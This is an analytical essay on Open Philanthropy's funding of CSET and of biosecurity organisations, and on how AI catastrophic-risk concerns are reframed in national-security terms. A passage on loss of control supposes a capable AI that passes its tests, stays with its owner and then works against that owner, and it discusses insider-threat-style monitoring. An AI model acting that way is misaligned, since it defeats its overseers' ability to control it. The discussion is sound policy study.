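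A drawback of this approach came up in the same interview. Wiblin asked whether anyone at CSET or elsewhere in Washington was considering machine-learning systems that could reason generally and take on new tasks as humans do. Toner replied that this was interesting to read about at weekends but was not part of her day job. She said there was "a healthy skepticism" about the idea in Washington, and that CSET wanted to be useful for near-term decisions. Such systems are close to what Open Philanthropy meant by transformative AI, so its largest grant had gone to a centre that was not working on the funder's central scenario in its first year.

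Someone who believes in capacity building can accept that if the same experts later turn to advanced systems. Toner's more recent remarks fit this view. When she became interim executive director in 2025, she told an interviewer for CSET that analysts once had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones, but could now often do concrete work on advanced systems too. However, she said this after years of rapid progress, and nobody in 2019 could be sure that CSET would still exist, with its reputation intact, when such work became possible.

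### What the funder thought could go wrong

Open Philanthropy published its reservations along with its reasons. It thought the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, so it might easily be too early to give policymakers useful advice. It also worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might bring this about by drawing attention to the links between AI and security. It was reassured because it believed CSET shared its caution. It also expected a new organisation to meet unpredictable difficulties. The case for the grant depended so much on Matheny that Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left.

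CSET's founder left in 2021, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support within months. If the funder's staff reconsidered that support, they must have decided that CSET could manage without him.

The funder did not list the possibility that CSET might inflame rivalry between the United States and China. The omission is strange because arms-race dynamics are one of the dangers the grant was supposed to reduce. As with the worry about regulation, CSET would draw attention to AI as a security issue, and officials would react in a way that does harm. If anything, this is more plausible for an arms race than for regulation, since defence officials buy weapons and assess rivals, but few regulate software companies.

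Matheny's checklist at IARPA included the question of how foreign intelligence services might misread a programme. One could have asked the same about CSET, a new Washington centre that studied Chinese AI and was led by a former intelligence official. Its plans gave some reason to ask, since it was going to assess foreign technology and had hired a former CIA specialist on Chinese science. In the summer of 2019 Toner told Wiblin and Harris that CSET chose many of its topics from conversations with officials, and that much of its early work was therefore about competition between the United States and China.

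There are innocent explanations for the omission. Open Philanthropy may have seen CSET as a remedy for arms-race thinking rather than a possible cause of it, and Toner did argue that year that talk of an AI arms race was premature. Open Philanthropy's staff may also have discussed the risk privately and left it off a page that the recipient was going to review. Either way, the published list is incomplete by the funder's own standards. The grant page does include the uncertainty that Muehlhauser described the following year, about whether an intervention will do good or harm, but applies it only to regulation.

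### A choice of audience

Open Philanthropy also funded openly risk-focused research in these years, so CSET did not replace that work. When Wiblin and Harris asked Toner where else people could work on AI policy, she said CSET was the obvious place for anyone interested in US national-security policy, while the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford looked at somewhat bigger and more global questions. The two groups could study related dangers for different readers.

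An openly risk-focused think tank in Washington would have had some advantages over CSET. It could have studied general AI from the beginning, without waiting for officials to take an interest, and its readers would have known what it was worried about. It would also have had less reason to view the subject from one government's perspective. But it would have had to create demand for its work among officials who doubted its premise, and its staff would probably have found it harder to move into defence or intelligence jobs. These were serious drawbacks for a funder who believed that the danger lay partly in the habits of those officials.

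The weak point in the funder's reasoning is the assumption that CSET would influence its readers more than they influenced it. A centre that takes its topics from officials may also adopt their priorities, including the focus on superiority that Open Philanthropy wanted to correct. The grant page has no plan for checking whether this was happening. The main protection was the judgement of Matheny and his colleagues.

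Commentators often attribute to Open Philanthropy a motive it did not state. They say that talk of an AI catastrophe carried a stigma in Washington in 2019, and that the funder paid for a think tank at Georgetown, with a director from the intelligence world, to make such talk respectable. Some also accuse it of concealment. Sources from 2019 partly support this account. Open Philanthropy wrote that it valued Matheny's standing with officials, and Toner told Wiblin and Harris that Georgetown had "really great cachet" in Washington and that people there were sceptical about general AI. But neither said that the funder chose a security think tank because an openly risk-focused one would have been an embarrassment. The commentators are inferring this, and the inference is reasonable because people who pay for credibility usually think they would have less of it otherwise.

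Matheny's career is evidence that writing publicly about human extinction does not always keep someone out of senior security posts. He had published a journal article with "Human Extinction" in the title, and he still became director of IARPA and joined a national commission. The article was about asteroids, however, and a warning about superintelligent machines might have been received less well. Both he and Danzig could raise strange dangers with security officials because those officials already trusted them.

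Chance may also have mattered more than either the funder or its critics suggest. Toner attributed CSET's creation to the demand for information in Washington, Matheny's availability and Georgetown's willingness to host it. Neither she nor Open Philanthropy mentioned a rival proposal for an openly risk-focused think tank in Washington with a leader of similar standing, so there may have been no such proposal to fund.

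## Did biosecurity grantmaking provide the model?

In April 2015, nearly four years before it launched CSET, Open Philanthropy began funding organisations that advised the US government on biological threats such as pandemics. It did not insist that they share its focus on the most extreme cases. The CSET grant closely resembles these earlier ones, but better preparation for disease helps nearly everyone, which is much less true of better advice on technological competition.

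### Epidemics as a security problem

Health security is the policy field that treats epidemics, natural or deliberate, as threats to national and international safety. When a new virus appears, people in the field share a hospital manager's concern about beds and staff, but they also want to know whether the government could keep working, whether soldiers abroad would fall ill, and whether somebody released the virus on purpose.

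"Biosecurity" is a looser word for much the same subject. *Human security as biosecurity* calls it "a nebulous term" and cites a definition that covers emerging diseases, biological warfare, laboratory safety and invasive species. People with different worries can therefore all describe their work as biosecurity, including those who worry mainly about human extinction.

American officials had been concerned about biological threats long before Open Philanthropy began working on them, especially after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Their interest had since declined, but the government still spent heavily on these threats, and few private donors funded scrutiny of that spending. Open Philanthropy saw an opportunity to improve public spending far larger than its own.

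### The grants and the reasons for them

The first recipient was the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which campaigned for better US policy on biological threats. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, and former senator Joseph Lieberman chaired the panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense*, the panel received $300,000 in April 2015 for its initial work, including a report with 33 recommendations, and $1.3 million in August 2016 to advocate for those recommendations. Open Philanthropy added $2.6 million in January 2018.

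The US government spends more on biosecurity than any other organisation in the world, so the funder expected better American policy to have effects well beyond the United States. It acknowledged that US biodefence goals were "not perfectly aligned" with its own aim of reducing global catastrophic risks from pathogens, but saw "substantial overlap". It also considered the panel's recommendations practical and largely uncontroversial. Bills in Congress already reflected two of the main ones, a national strategy and a White House council to coordinate biodefence. In public, the funder used the panel's language. Jaime Yassif, its programme officer for biosecurity, told the homeland-security news site HSToday that "biological threats are among the most important risks to our safety and security".

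Open Philanthropy's largest early biosecurity grant, $16 million over three years, went to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in January 2017. The centre dates from 1998, and many people it trained had gone on to government jobs. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) names two gaps the grant was meant to fill: hardly anyone in biosecurity was working explicitly on global catastrophic risks, and the field had little independent policy research. The centre depended on government grants and contracts, and Open Philanthropy thought private money would let the centre choose its own projects and give more candid advice.

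The centre gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did. It planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on them and the rest on general health security. Open Philanthropy was content with this because the same systems serve both purposes. Disease surveillance and the distribution of medicines matter in any epidemic, and may also stop a local outbreak from becoming a global one. Open Philanthropy listed as one risk of the grant that some work on global catastrophes "may be controversial", but did not explain why.

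In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to reduce the dangers of weapons of mass destruction. Sam Nunn, one of the two senators behind the Nunn–Lugar Act, had founded NTI in 2001 with the philanthropist Ted Turner. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* cites NTI's success in nuclear security and with foreign governments. Open Philanthropy was also confident in Elizabeth Cameron, who had worked on the White House National Security Council staff before taking over the programme. It did not expect NTI to share its degree of focus on catastrophe, but it did expect some relevant results.

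| Recipient | Before CSET's launch in January 2019 | From then to February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $2.74 million (October 2016), $16 million (January 2017) | $20.19 million (September 2019) |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $6 million (October 2017), $1.9 million (November 2018) | $8 million (February 2020) |
| Biodefense panel | $0.3 million (April 2015), $1.3 million (August 2016), $0.5 million (February 2017), $2.59 million (January 2018) | $2.97 million (February 2020) |
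| Total | $31.3 million | $31.2 million |

The grants made before CSET's launch total a little over half of the $55 million CSET received at once. They included $2.74 million from Open Philanthropy for a Johns Hopkins fellowship for future leaders in biosecurity. All three recipients received more in the year after CSET opened. Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins centre its largest grant so far, and Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* describes continued support for the panel under that new name. Open Philanthropy gave NTI a further $7.8 million in 2023.

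### A name for the worst cases

In 2017 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security named the most extreme risks in its field "global catastrophic biological risks". Its working definition covers events in which biological agents "could lead to sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments, international bodies and the private sector together could not control. The agents might emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory, or be deliberately created and released. *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* adds that such events, if unchecked, would cause great suffering, loss of life, and lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations, social stability or global security.

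The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not mention extinction. The test is whether the world's institutions could keep the event under control, which people in health security already studied, and they already knew the causes. An epidemiologist could therefore study the worst cases as extreme versions of familiar events, without first accepting that effects on distant generations should guide policy. The centre called these risks a special category that deserved its own study, partly because something could probably be done about them.

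The definition is open enough that people can disagree about what falls under it. COVID-19 caused around fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and for long periods no government or company could control it. Yet *For the Good of the Globe*, which uses the Johns Hopkins definition, treats it as minor compared with the catastrophes that might still come. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) uses a narrower definition, limited to events that could severely damage human civilization and might threaten its long-term survival. This is closer to what the funder had in mind.

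The case based on extinction was also made publicly. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, published in the field's own journal, *Health Security*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) applied the expected-value argument for preventing extinction to advanced bioweapons. They roughly estimated that reducing extinction risk could be more cost-effective than work on smaller biological risks, even with conservative assumptions. By 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie was investigating biosecurity grants for Open Philanthropy.

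The new term spread among the grantees. When NTI announced the $1.9 million grant, it said the money would expand its efforts against global catastrophic biological risks, and the $8 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 was partly for the same purpose. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security makes recommendations for heightening awareness and motivating action* introduces a report on how to communicate about the subject, meant to help advocates win international support. In biosecurity, organisations that had given the worst cases less priority adopted more of the funder's vocabulary. That is some evidence that a funder can work through established security institutions without losing its own concern, though a grantee can easily adopt a term that a donor likes.

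### Clade X and Event 201

The Johns Hopkins centre had long used tabletop exercises, in which people play decision-makers and respond as the organisers reveal how a crisis unfolds. Open Philanthropy had counted Atlantic Storm, a 2005 simulation of a smallpox attack, among the centre's most valuable work, and then helped pay for two more exercises.

Clade X took place in Washington on 15 May 2018 and simulated a series of National Security Council meetings. The players were eight former senior officials and a sitting member of Congress, according to the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018). The centre's staff acted as experts and facilitators. A former senator played the Secretary of Defense, and a former general counsel of the CIA played its director. About 150 people watched in the room, and anyone could follow a live stream.

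In the scenario, a new respiratory disease breaks out in Germany and Venezuela. Scientists identify a parainfluenza virus, from a common family of respiratory viruses, that carries genetic elements of the far deadlier Nipah virus. A fringe group that wants to reduce the human population then claims to have made and released it, and the authorities confirm the claim. There is no vaccine, and within a year the disease kills 150 million people, including 15 million in the United States. The death toll is about 2% of the world's population, a catastrophe by almost any definition but far short of extinction.

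The centre drew six recommendations from the exercise, set out in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018):

- Develop the ability to produce vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months.
- Build a strong and lasting system for global health security.
- Build a national public health system that can manage a pandemic.
- Plan how to use all American healthcare resources in a catastrophe.
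- Adopt an international strategy for research that increases the risk of a pandemic.
- Prepare the national-security community to prevent, detect and respond to infectious disease.

Most of these would be useful in a much milder epidemic, so an official could support them without believing anyone would ever engineer a virus like the one in the exercise.

Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* records that the centre's staff presented the results to congressional staff, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, later ran an adapted version for a commission, with two members of Congress among the players, according to its *Clade X pandemic simulation exercise*.

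Event 201, held in New York on 18 October 2019, was less of a national-security exercise. The centre organised it with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, and the 15 players came from business, government and public health in several countries. They included a former deputy director of the CIA, a Lufthansa executive, and George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* describes a scenario in which a coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people on Brazilian farms, spreads through crowded South American cities and reaches the rest of the world by air. No vaccine can be ready in the first year, and 65 million people die in eighteen months.

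The three organisers published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020. *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020) asks governments and companies to plan together how to use corporate resources, enlarge international stockpiles of medicines, keep travel and trade going, and increase the capacity to make vaccines, treatments and tests. It also asks businesses to campaign for better preparedness, international organisations to limit the economic damage, and governments and the media to prepare for misinformation.

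A week later, with a real coronavirus spreading in China, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had to explain in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that Event 201 had not been a prediction.

It is hard to tell whether either exercise changed how governments behaved. The briefings show that officials were willing to listen. But *For the Good of the Globe* attributes part of the harm from COVID-19 to poorly coordinated national responses, which both sets of recommendations were meant to prevent.

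### The weight of one funder

The $16 million grant came to about $5.3 million a year, and Open Philanthropy expected it to raise the Johns Hopkins centre's annual budget to roughly $8 million. If the centre spent the grant evenly, about two-thirds of its money came from one private donor. The centre gained independence from the government but would have found it hard to ignore the donor's priorities. It had agreed to take continuing input from Open Philanthropy, which planned to discuss with the centre how to prioritise its projects.

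People moved between the funder and its grantees too. Yassif investigated the $6 million grant to NTI while at Open Philanthropy and later joined NTI to run the projects that the $1.9 million paid for. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET. Such moves are common in a small field and put people where their knowledge is useful, but they also leave fewer outsiders who might question the funder's judgement.

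An EA Forum user who had talked to several biosecurity researchers wrote in *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* that they were excited about a major new funder but wary of the sudden change in which research could most easily get money. Some established researchers had turned to global catastrophic biological risks, which their colleagues thought a valid concern but not one that should crowd out everything else. The user warned that this was a pieced-together impression and partly interpretation, and suggested that Open Philanthropy pay for an outside assessment of its influence.

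A professional adviser to philanthropists, who admitted to being biased, replied that other funders also steer research and that elected governments tend to neglect future generations and benefits shared by the whole world. The adviser added that Open Philanthropy could also fund ordinary biosecurity if that field was short of money. Another reader was less confident, because sudden large changes more easily make a field worse than better, and proposed a survey of leading researchers. A third wanted a stronger objection than the general value of diversity, for example that requiring research to be relevant to catastrophes might leave too little money for the basic research on which protection against them depends.

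The adviser's first point is correct, but government money comes through many agencies with different purposes, while one foundation can change a small field's direction with a single decision. The criticism would be more serious if work on catastrophes had replaced ordinary preparedness, but at Johns Hopkins, at least, the plan left two-thirds of the effort for the latter.

### A parallel with CSET

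Open Philanthropy's pages on its early biosecurity grants do not discuss AI policy. Its stated reasons for the CSET grant concerned the habits of defence officials and the qualities of Jason Matheny. The precedent Muehlhauser described in 2020 was nuclear. It is therefore safer to call biosecurity a parallel than a model the funder deliberately copied. Event 201 could not have influenced the CSET grant, which was made nine months earlier.

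Still, the two fields shared people and money. Matheny had worked for the Johns Hopkins centre under its earlier name, the Center for Biosecurity, and the biosecurity programme paid for CSET's project on the biosciences. Both programmes looked for leaders whom officials already trusted, such as Cameron and Matheny, and gave them flexible funding. Some of this may reflect how Open Philanthropy liked to work in any field.

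If the funder did take a lesson from biosecurity, it should have noticed that the two fields were different. Biosecurity had an established profession, with its own journal, treaty meetings and public agencies, and experienced people could tell the funder when its priorities looked wrong. The study of AI and national security had little of this in 2019, and CSET would train many of the people who might otherwise have criticised it.

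A country that detects an outbreak early also protects its rivals, which is one reason NTI could plan biosecurity work in China and Gao could take part in Event 201. A military lead in AI, by contrast, is valuable largely because the other side does not have it, so a government has reasons to hurry and to keep its methods secret. Measures against accidents are an exception, because a reliable way to stop a military system from misfiring would make both sides safer. The CNAS working group with Russian and Chinese experts tried to find such measures.

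Biosecurity work also deals with rivalry between states. Yassif and colleagues write about how to dissuade states from developing biological weapons, and the organisers of Event 201 warned that countries may refuse to share scarce medical supplies in a catastrophe. Research on dangerous pathogens can also cause the outbreak it is meant to prevent, which is why Clade X ended with a recommendation on such research. Even so, most of what the biosecurity grantees proposed was closer to the first grant in Muehlhauser's worked example, which could fail but not do harm. Advice on how the United States should compete with China is hard to describe that way.

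The largest difference is in what the funder wanted from officials. It wanted biodefence officials to do more of what they were already trying to do and to prepare for worse cases, but it wanted defence officials to care less about technological superiority and more about accidents and arms races. A biosecurity grantee that never thought about extinction would still have improved the world's defences against disease, whereas if CSET neglected accidents and arms races, it would mainly be helping officials to stay ahead technologically.

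## What changes when a catastrophic-risk concern is put in national-security terms?

People who write for defence officials have to start from problems the officials already recognise. These include unreliable weapons and rivals with dangerous new technologies, but in 2019 they did not include an AI system that nobody could control. How a concern is worded therefore affects which parts of it reach officials and which remedies seem natural.

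| Concern | In security terms | What survives | What drops out | Remedy the wording suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Reliability and testing | Systems fail in conditions their designers did not expect | Failures too rare to find by testing; harm when tested systems interact | Test ranges, red teams, standards |
| Misuse | Proliferation | Dangerous capabilities spread to people who would use them | Misuse by one's own government | Export controls, secrecy, licences |
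| Races between developers | Strategic stability | Haste makes every side less safe | Companies racing each other inside one country | Talks, limits, confidence-building |
| Loss of control | No ready equivalent | Human command over weapons | A capable system that acts against its owners | Human approval, shutdown procedures |

### Accidents become a testing problem

In February 2020, Open Philanthropy commissioned a report on how the US Defense Department tests deep-learning systems, paying WestExec Advisors, a Washington consultancy, $540,000 to write and distribute it. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* lists the contract under potential risks from advanced AI. The report was written by Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense; Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA; and Gabrielle Chefitz of WestExec. CSET hosted the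 launch that October, and Richard Danzig, who had written "Technology Roulette", chaired the discussion.

Flournoy and her co-authors thought the Defense Department had a good testing system for conventional weapons but a poor one for machine learning. They worried about brittleness, a system's tendency to do well on familiar inputs and fail abruptly on others. Suitable data was hard to get, and AI components were hard to combine with larger systems. An enemy would also try to cause failures, for example by corrupting the data from which a system learns. CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development* reports that they recommended research with industry and universities, a body in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to coordinate testing, and a testing framework that matched the risk of each system. Flournoy also called for more red-teaming, in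 which a friendly group attacks a system to find its weaknesses. ITEA's *ONLINE Issues* (2020), from a professional association of test engineers, counts eleven recommendations in the report. One was that Congress should give the department more flexible authority to buy testing tools from private companies.

All of this is sensible, and someone who fears catastrophic accidents could support every item. But the reasons given for it are less common in writing about catastrophe. According to the summary of CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing*, better testing increases trust in AI systems and so speeds up their deployment. Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said at the launch that some colleagues feared testing would become a "bottleneck". Flournoy and others agreed that the department might lose its technical advantage if it failed to balance thorough testing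 with speed (CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively on AI*). Someone worried about catastrophe might conclude that the military should not field some systems at all. Test results can support that conclusion, but *Building Trust Through Testing* presents testing mainly as a way to field systems sooner.

Testing also deals with one system at a time. Two navies could each test their own drones thoroughly and still not know what would happen when the drones met at sea. Danzig's "emergent effects" arise from such interactions, and a country can reproduce them on its own test range only by guessing at the other country's machines.

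The Pentagon did take up the subject, but progress was slow. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), its guide to testing AI-enabled systems, covers emergent behaviour and "calibrated trust", which means that operators trust a system as much as it deserves. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint AI Center, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI. More than four years after Flournoy's report, CNAS (2025) was still recommending faster and more iterative testing.

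### Misuse becomes proliferation

Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or the means to make them, to more states and groups. The word suits fears about AI-designed pathogens well, because the danger is that the ability to make them reaches people who would use it. It is also associated with remedies that governments know how to use, such as export controls, licences and guarded facilities.

These remedies work best on things that are scarce and countable. The Nunn–Lugar programme could count the warheads it destroyed, but someone who steals a trained AI model can copy it without limit. Advanced chips are more like fissile material, which helps explain why people who think in terms of proliferation so often propose controls on hardware.

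The term "non-proliferation" implies a division between responsible owners of a technology and everyone else, and an analyst who advises a government will usually count that government among the responsible owners. Yet one of the misuses Open Philanthropy feared was an authoritarian government using AI to entrench itself. Non-proliferation offers little protection against this if that government already has the technology, or if a democratic government that has it becomes less democratic.

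### Races become a question of stability

Strategic stability exists when no state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to rush to build more arms. Paul Scharre of CNAS applied this kind of thinking to AI in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019). He thought each country was in less danger from falling behind than from the perception of a race, which would make everyone deploy unsafe systems.

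His example was an AI system that can break into an adversary's computer networks. The first government to deploy one would gain a great deal, so a government that suspected its adversary was close to having one might cut testing short. The adversary could reason the same way. Both could then release systems they do not understand, even if their suspicions about each other were wrong.

Scharre recommended more public money for AI safety research and tests of how systems perform when an enemy is trying to defeat them. He wanted defence and intelligence agencies to set up red teams, and he wanted the United States to discuss with China and Russia which uses of AI carried unacceptable risks of escalation or loss of control. He also asked officials to tone down talk of an arms race because it could become self-fulfilling. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 post, Muehlhauser listed both Scharre's article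 and Flournoy's report as helpful work.

Two years later, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that there was no AI arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which two or more nations must be increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic pressures. He judged military spending on AI far too small to qualify, but still thought that competition could lead militaries to cut corners. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military learns to use the technology.

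Scharre describes the same central mechanism as people worried about catastrophe, so putting this concern in national-security terms changes it less than the others. But the competitors he describes are states. Two American companies racing to release a more capable model do not threaten strategic stability in the usual sense, and a treaty with Beijing would not slow either of them down unless it led to domestic rules.

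The same vocabulary can also support a very different message. In 2019, Scharre had asked American readers to worry about their own government's haste as well as that of others. A 2023 Foreign Affairs essay on China and AI, which CNAS also promoted, warned that Beijing's hurry to make progress had invited disaster before. The essay took the danger of machine-speed war seriously, but a reader could conclude from it that carelessness was a Chinese problem, and might well decide that the safest course was for the United States to develop the technology first.

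### Loss of control has two meanings

Security writers usually use "loss of control" to talk about weapons. A commander loses control when a system selects the wrong target or when fighting moves too fast for people to follow. *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, records the organisers' concern about uses of AI that could "loosen human control over the means of war".

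Open Philanthropy also feared that humanity could lose control of AI agents in general. In 2019 Scharre told readers not to fear a robot uprising, because the real threat would come from humans. The introduction to a *Policy Roundtable* on AI in the Texas National Security Review similarly said that some of the biggest effects on international security came from sources other than superintelligence or "killer robots".

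The difficulty is partly conceptual, because neither reliability testing nor non-proliferation covers a highly capable system that passes its tests, stays with its lawful owner and then works against that owner. Reliability testing looks for systems that fail to do what their designers specified, and non-proliferation aims to keep systems away from the wrong people. The closest equivalent in security practice is probably the insider threat, an employee who passes every background check but betrays the organisation. Agencies limit the damage by giving each person only the access they need and watching for unusual behaviour, and engineers could treat AI agents the same way. The comparison fails if an agent is much more capable than the people watching it, which is the case Open Philanthropy cared about most.

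### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main text of the Copenhagen School, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how an issue becomes a matter of security, a process they call securitization. A speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable. This is only an attempt at securitization unless an audience accepts the claim. If it does, the speaker can justify exceptional measures that people would reject in ordinary politics, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal rules.

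Securitization theory does not depend on whether the threat is real. Officials can treat a trivial danger as a security matter and leave a grave one to ordinary politics.

A former official or the head of an AI company might tell Congress or the White House that the United States will be at China's mercy if it loses its lead in AI. The exceptional measures they seek might be sweeping controls on trade in chips, or permission to deploy AI with less testing than other equipment needs.

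Warnings of human extinction, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, also describe a threat to survival, but the threat is to humanity rather than the United States. China is a possible partner in preventing human extinction, since Chinese people would die too, but it is the most likely source of a threat to the United States. This change in what needs protecting matters more than anything in the table, and it can happen without any change to the technical claims about AI.

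By the Copenhagen School's standard, Flournoy and her co-authors did not securitize much. A coordinating body and more flexible budgets are ordinary administration, and Scharre was trying to talk officials out of a sense of emergency. A funder can therefore support national-security framing without supporting securitization. Later scholars, often called the Paris School, would be less reassured. They look for securitization in routine work, such as surveillance and the daily habits of bureaucracies, so they would think it matters that defence departments now have permanent staff whose job is to think about AI. Their approach describes a think tank's influence better than a focus on declared emergencies does, but it is harder to test, because almost anything a security agency does would count as evidence.

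### The cooperative side of security

Security officials can cooperate with rivals, though critics of securitization sometimes write as if they only know how to compete. In one large example, the Nunn–Lugar program paid a former enemy to dismantle weapons. Barack Obama called it one of America's "smartest and most successful national security programs". During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit some nuclear delivery systems that both considered destabilising, and the United States encouraged other countries to adopt safeguards against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

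Scharre described what security scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state arms itself for defence, a rival sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up less safe. In Lawfare, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution explained how AI might create a new security dilemma and proposed ways to reduce the risk. Confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of exercises or direct lines between commanders, exist for this purpose.

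Officials' views of what is acceptable can also change. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo against nuclear weapons developed gradually after 1945. American leaders seriously considered using them in Korea in 1953 but not in the Gulf War of 1991, when small ones might have had a military use. Other scholars dispute how much the taboo explains. Still, nuclear weapons' status as a security issue throughout this period did not prevent restraint.

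So security framing allows cooperation but does not make it likely. Conditions for cooperation were unusually good under Nunn–Lugar, because Moscow could not afford to guard its own arsenal and Washington did not want the warheads. Neither the United States nor China is in that position with AI.

### The safety co-option argument

Khlaaf and Myers West are from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the technology industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used talk of an arms race and existential risk to replace strict safety standards with weaker ones.

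Chauncey Starr was a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. He distinguished the job of engineers, who estimate how much harm a system might do, from that of society, which sets a threshold, through its representatives and regulators, for how much harm it will accept. During the nuclear arms race, he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life, and a design target far below it.

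Engineers still work with numerical thresholds. Four "safety integrity levels" limit how often a protective system may fail when needed, from one time in ten at the loosest level to one in 10,000 at the strictest. To show that a system meets its threshold, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

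Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use established safety terms but have changed their meaning. They say Google DeepMind uses a safety case to set a target, although a safety case is meant to prove that a system meets a target derived elsewhere. Companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. They usually use "red-teaming" to mean coaxing harmful answers out of a model, whereas in cybersecurity it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an intruder. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that a military official who sees the familiar terms may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety", and that fear of China gives officials a reason to hurry, leaving the United States with less dependable weapons.

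They are right that a promise to avoid catastrophe is much vaguer than a permitted failure rate, and that an official could easily confuse the two. They also have evidence that the Pentagon moved in the direction they describe. Its Task Force Lima, which studied the military use of general-purpose models, evaluated broad capabilities, and a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" succeeded it.

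The causal claim is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify a weapon that passed because of the new vocabulary and would have failed under the old thresholds. Their most serious examples come from Gaza, where they say the Israeli military used poorly tested AI to recommend targets, but they do not show that ideas from AI safety led the military to do this.

Open Philanthropy's own record also counts against part of the charge. The Flournoy report was about test and evaluation, verification and validation, the tradition that Khlaaf and Myers West defend. Open Philanthropy also sponsored a National Academies study of machine learning in safety-critical systems, which was meant to describe how engineers make such systems safe and how to measure the cost of failures. Good Ventures lists that grant at $309,441. At least some money from people worried about existential risk therefore went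 to conventional safety engineering. But Flournoy and her co-authors did promise faster deployment and warn about adversaries, and Khlaaf and Myers West think this reasoning will weaken standards.

It may also be impossible to show that modern AI meets the old thresholds. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that experts consider this infeasible for machine learning. Testing cannot easily substitute for that understanding. To be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, officials would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, because a system that fails at that rate has roughly a 5% chance of passing them all (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). The trials also have to resemble real use, but an enemy will try to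 create conditions that the tests did not cover.

Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that a military should not rely on a system if nobody can show that it is safe enough. That is a strong answer for a targeting system, but it is less helpful for a general-purpose model that millions of people already use for purposes its developer never specified. A failure rate for one approved use is irrelevant to whether such a model could help someone make a pathogen, while a capability evaluation at least addresses that question.

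Khlaaf and Myers West's use of Starr raises an awkward point for effective altruists. Starr thought that autocratic societies treat the social cost of a danger as simply proportional to its expected harm, which makes decisions almost automatic, while democracies also consider how people feel about different risks. The expected-value argument for preventing extinction looks more like the first method, and a small group of donors and researchers made it. Khlaaf and Myers West can ask who authorised that group to decide what counts as an acceptable risk, even if they don't show that it was wrong about AI.

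### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

In February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance said in a speech in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

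The changes announced that year to the two bodies' duties were smaller than their new names suggest. The British institute went on testing whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. It gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also took on assessing foreign AI systems, including for possible back doors, and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considered a burden on American companies.

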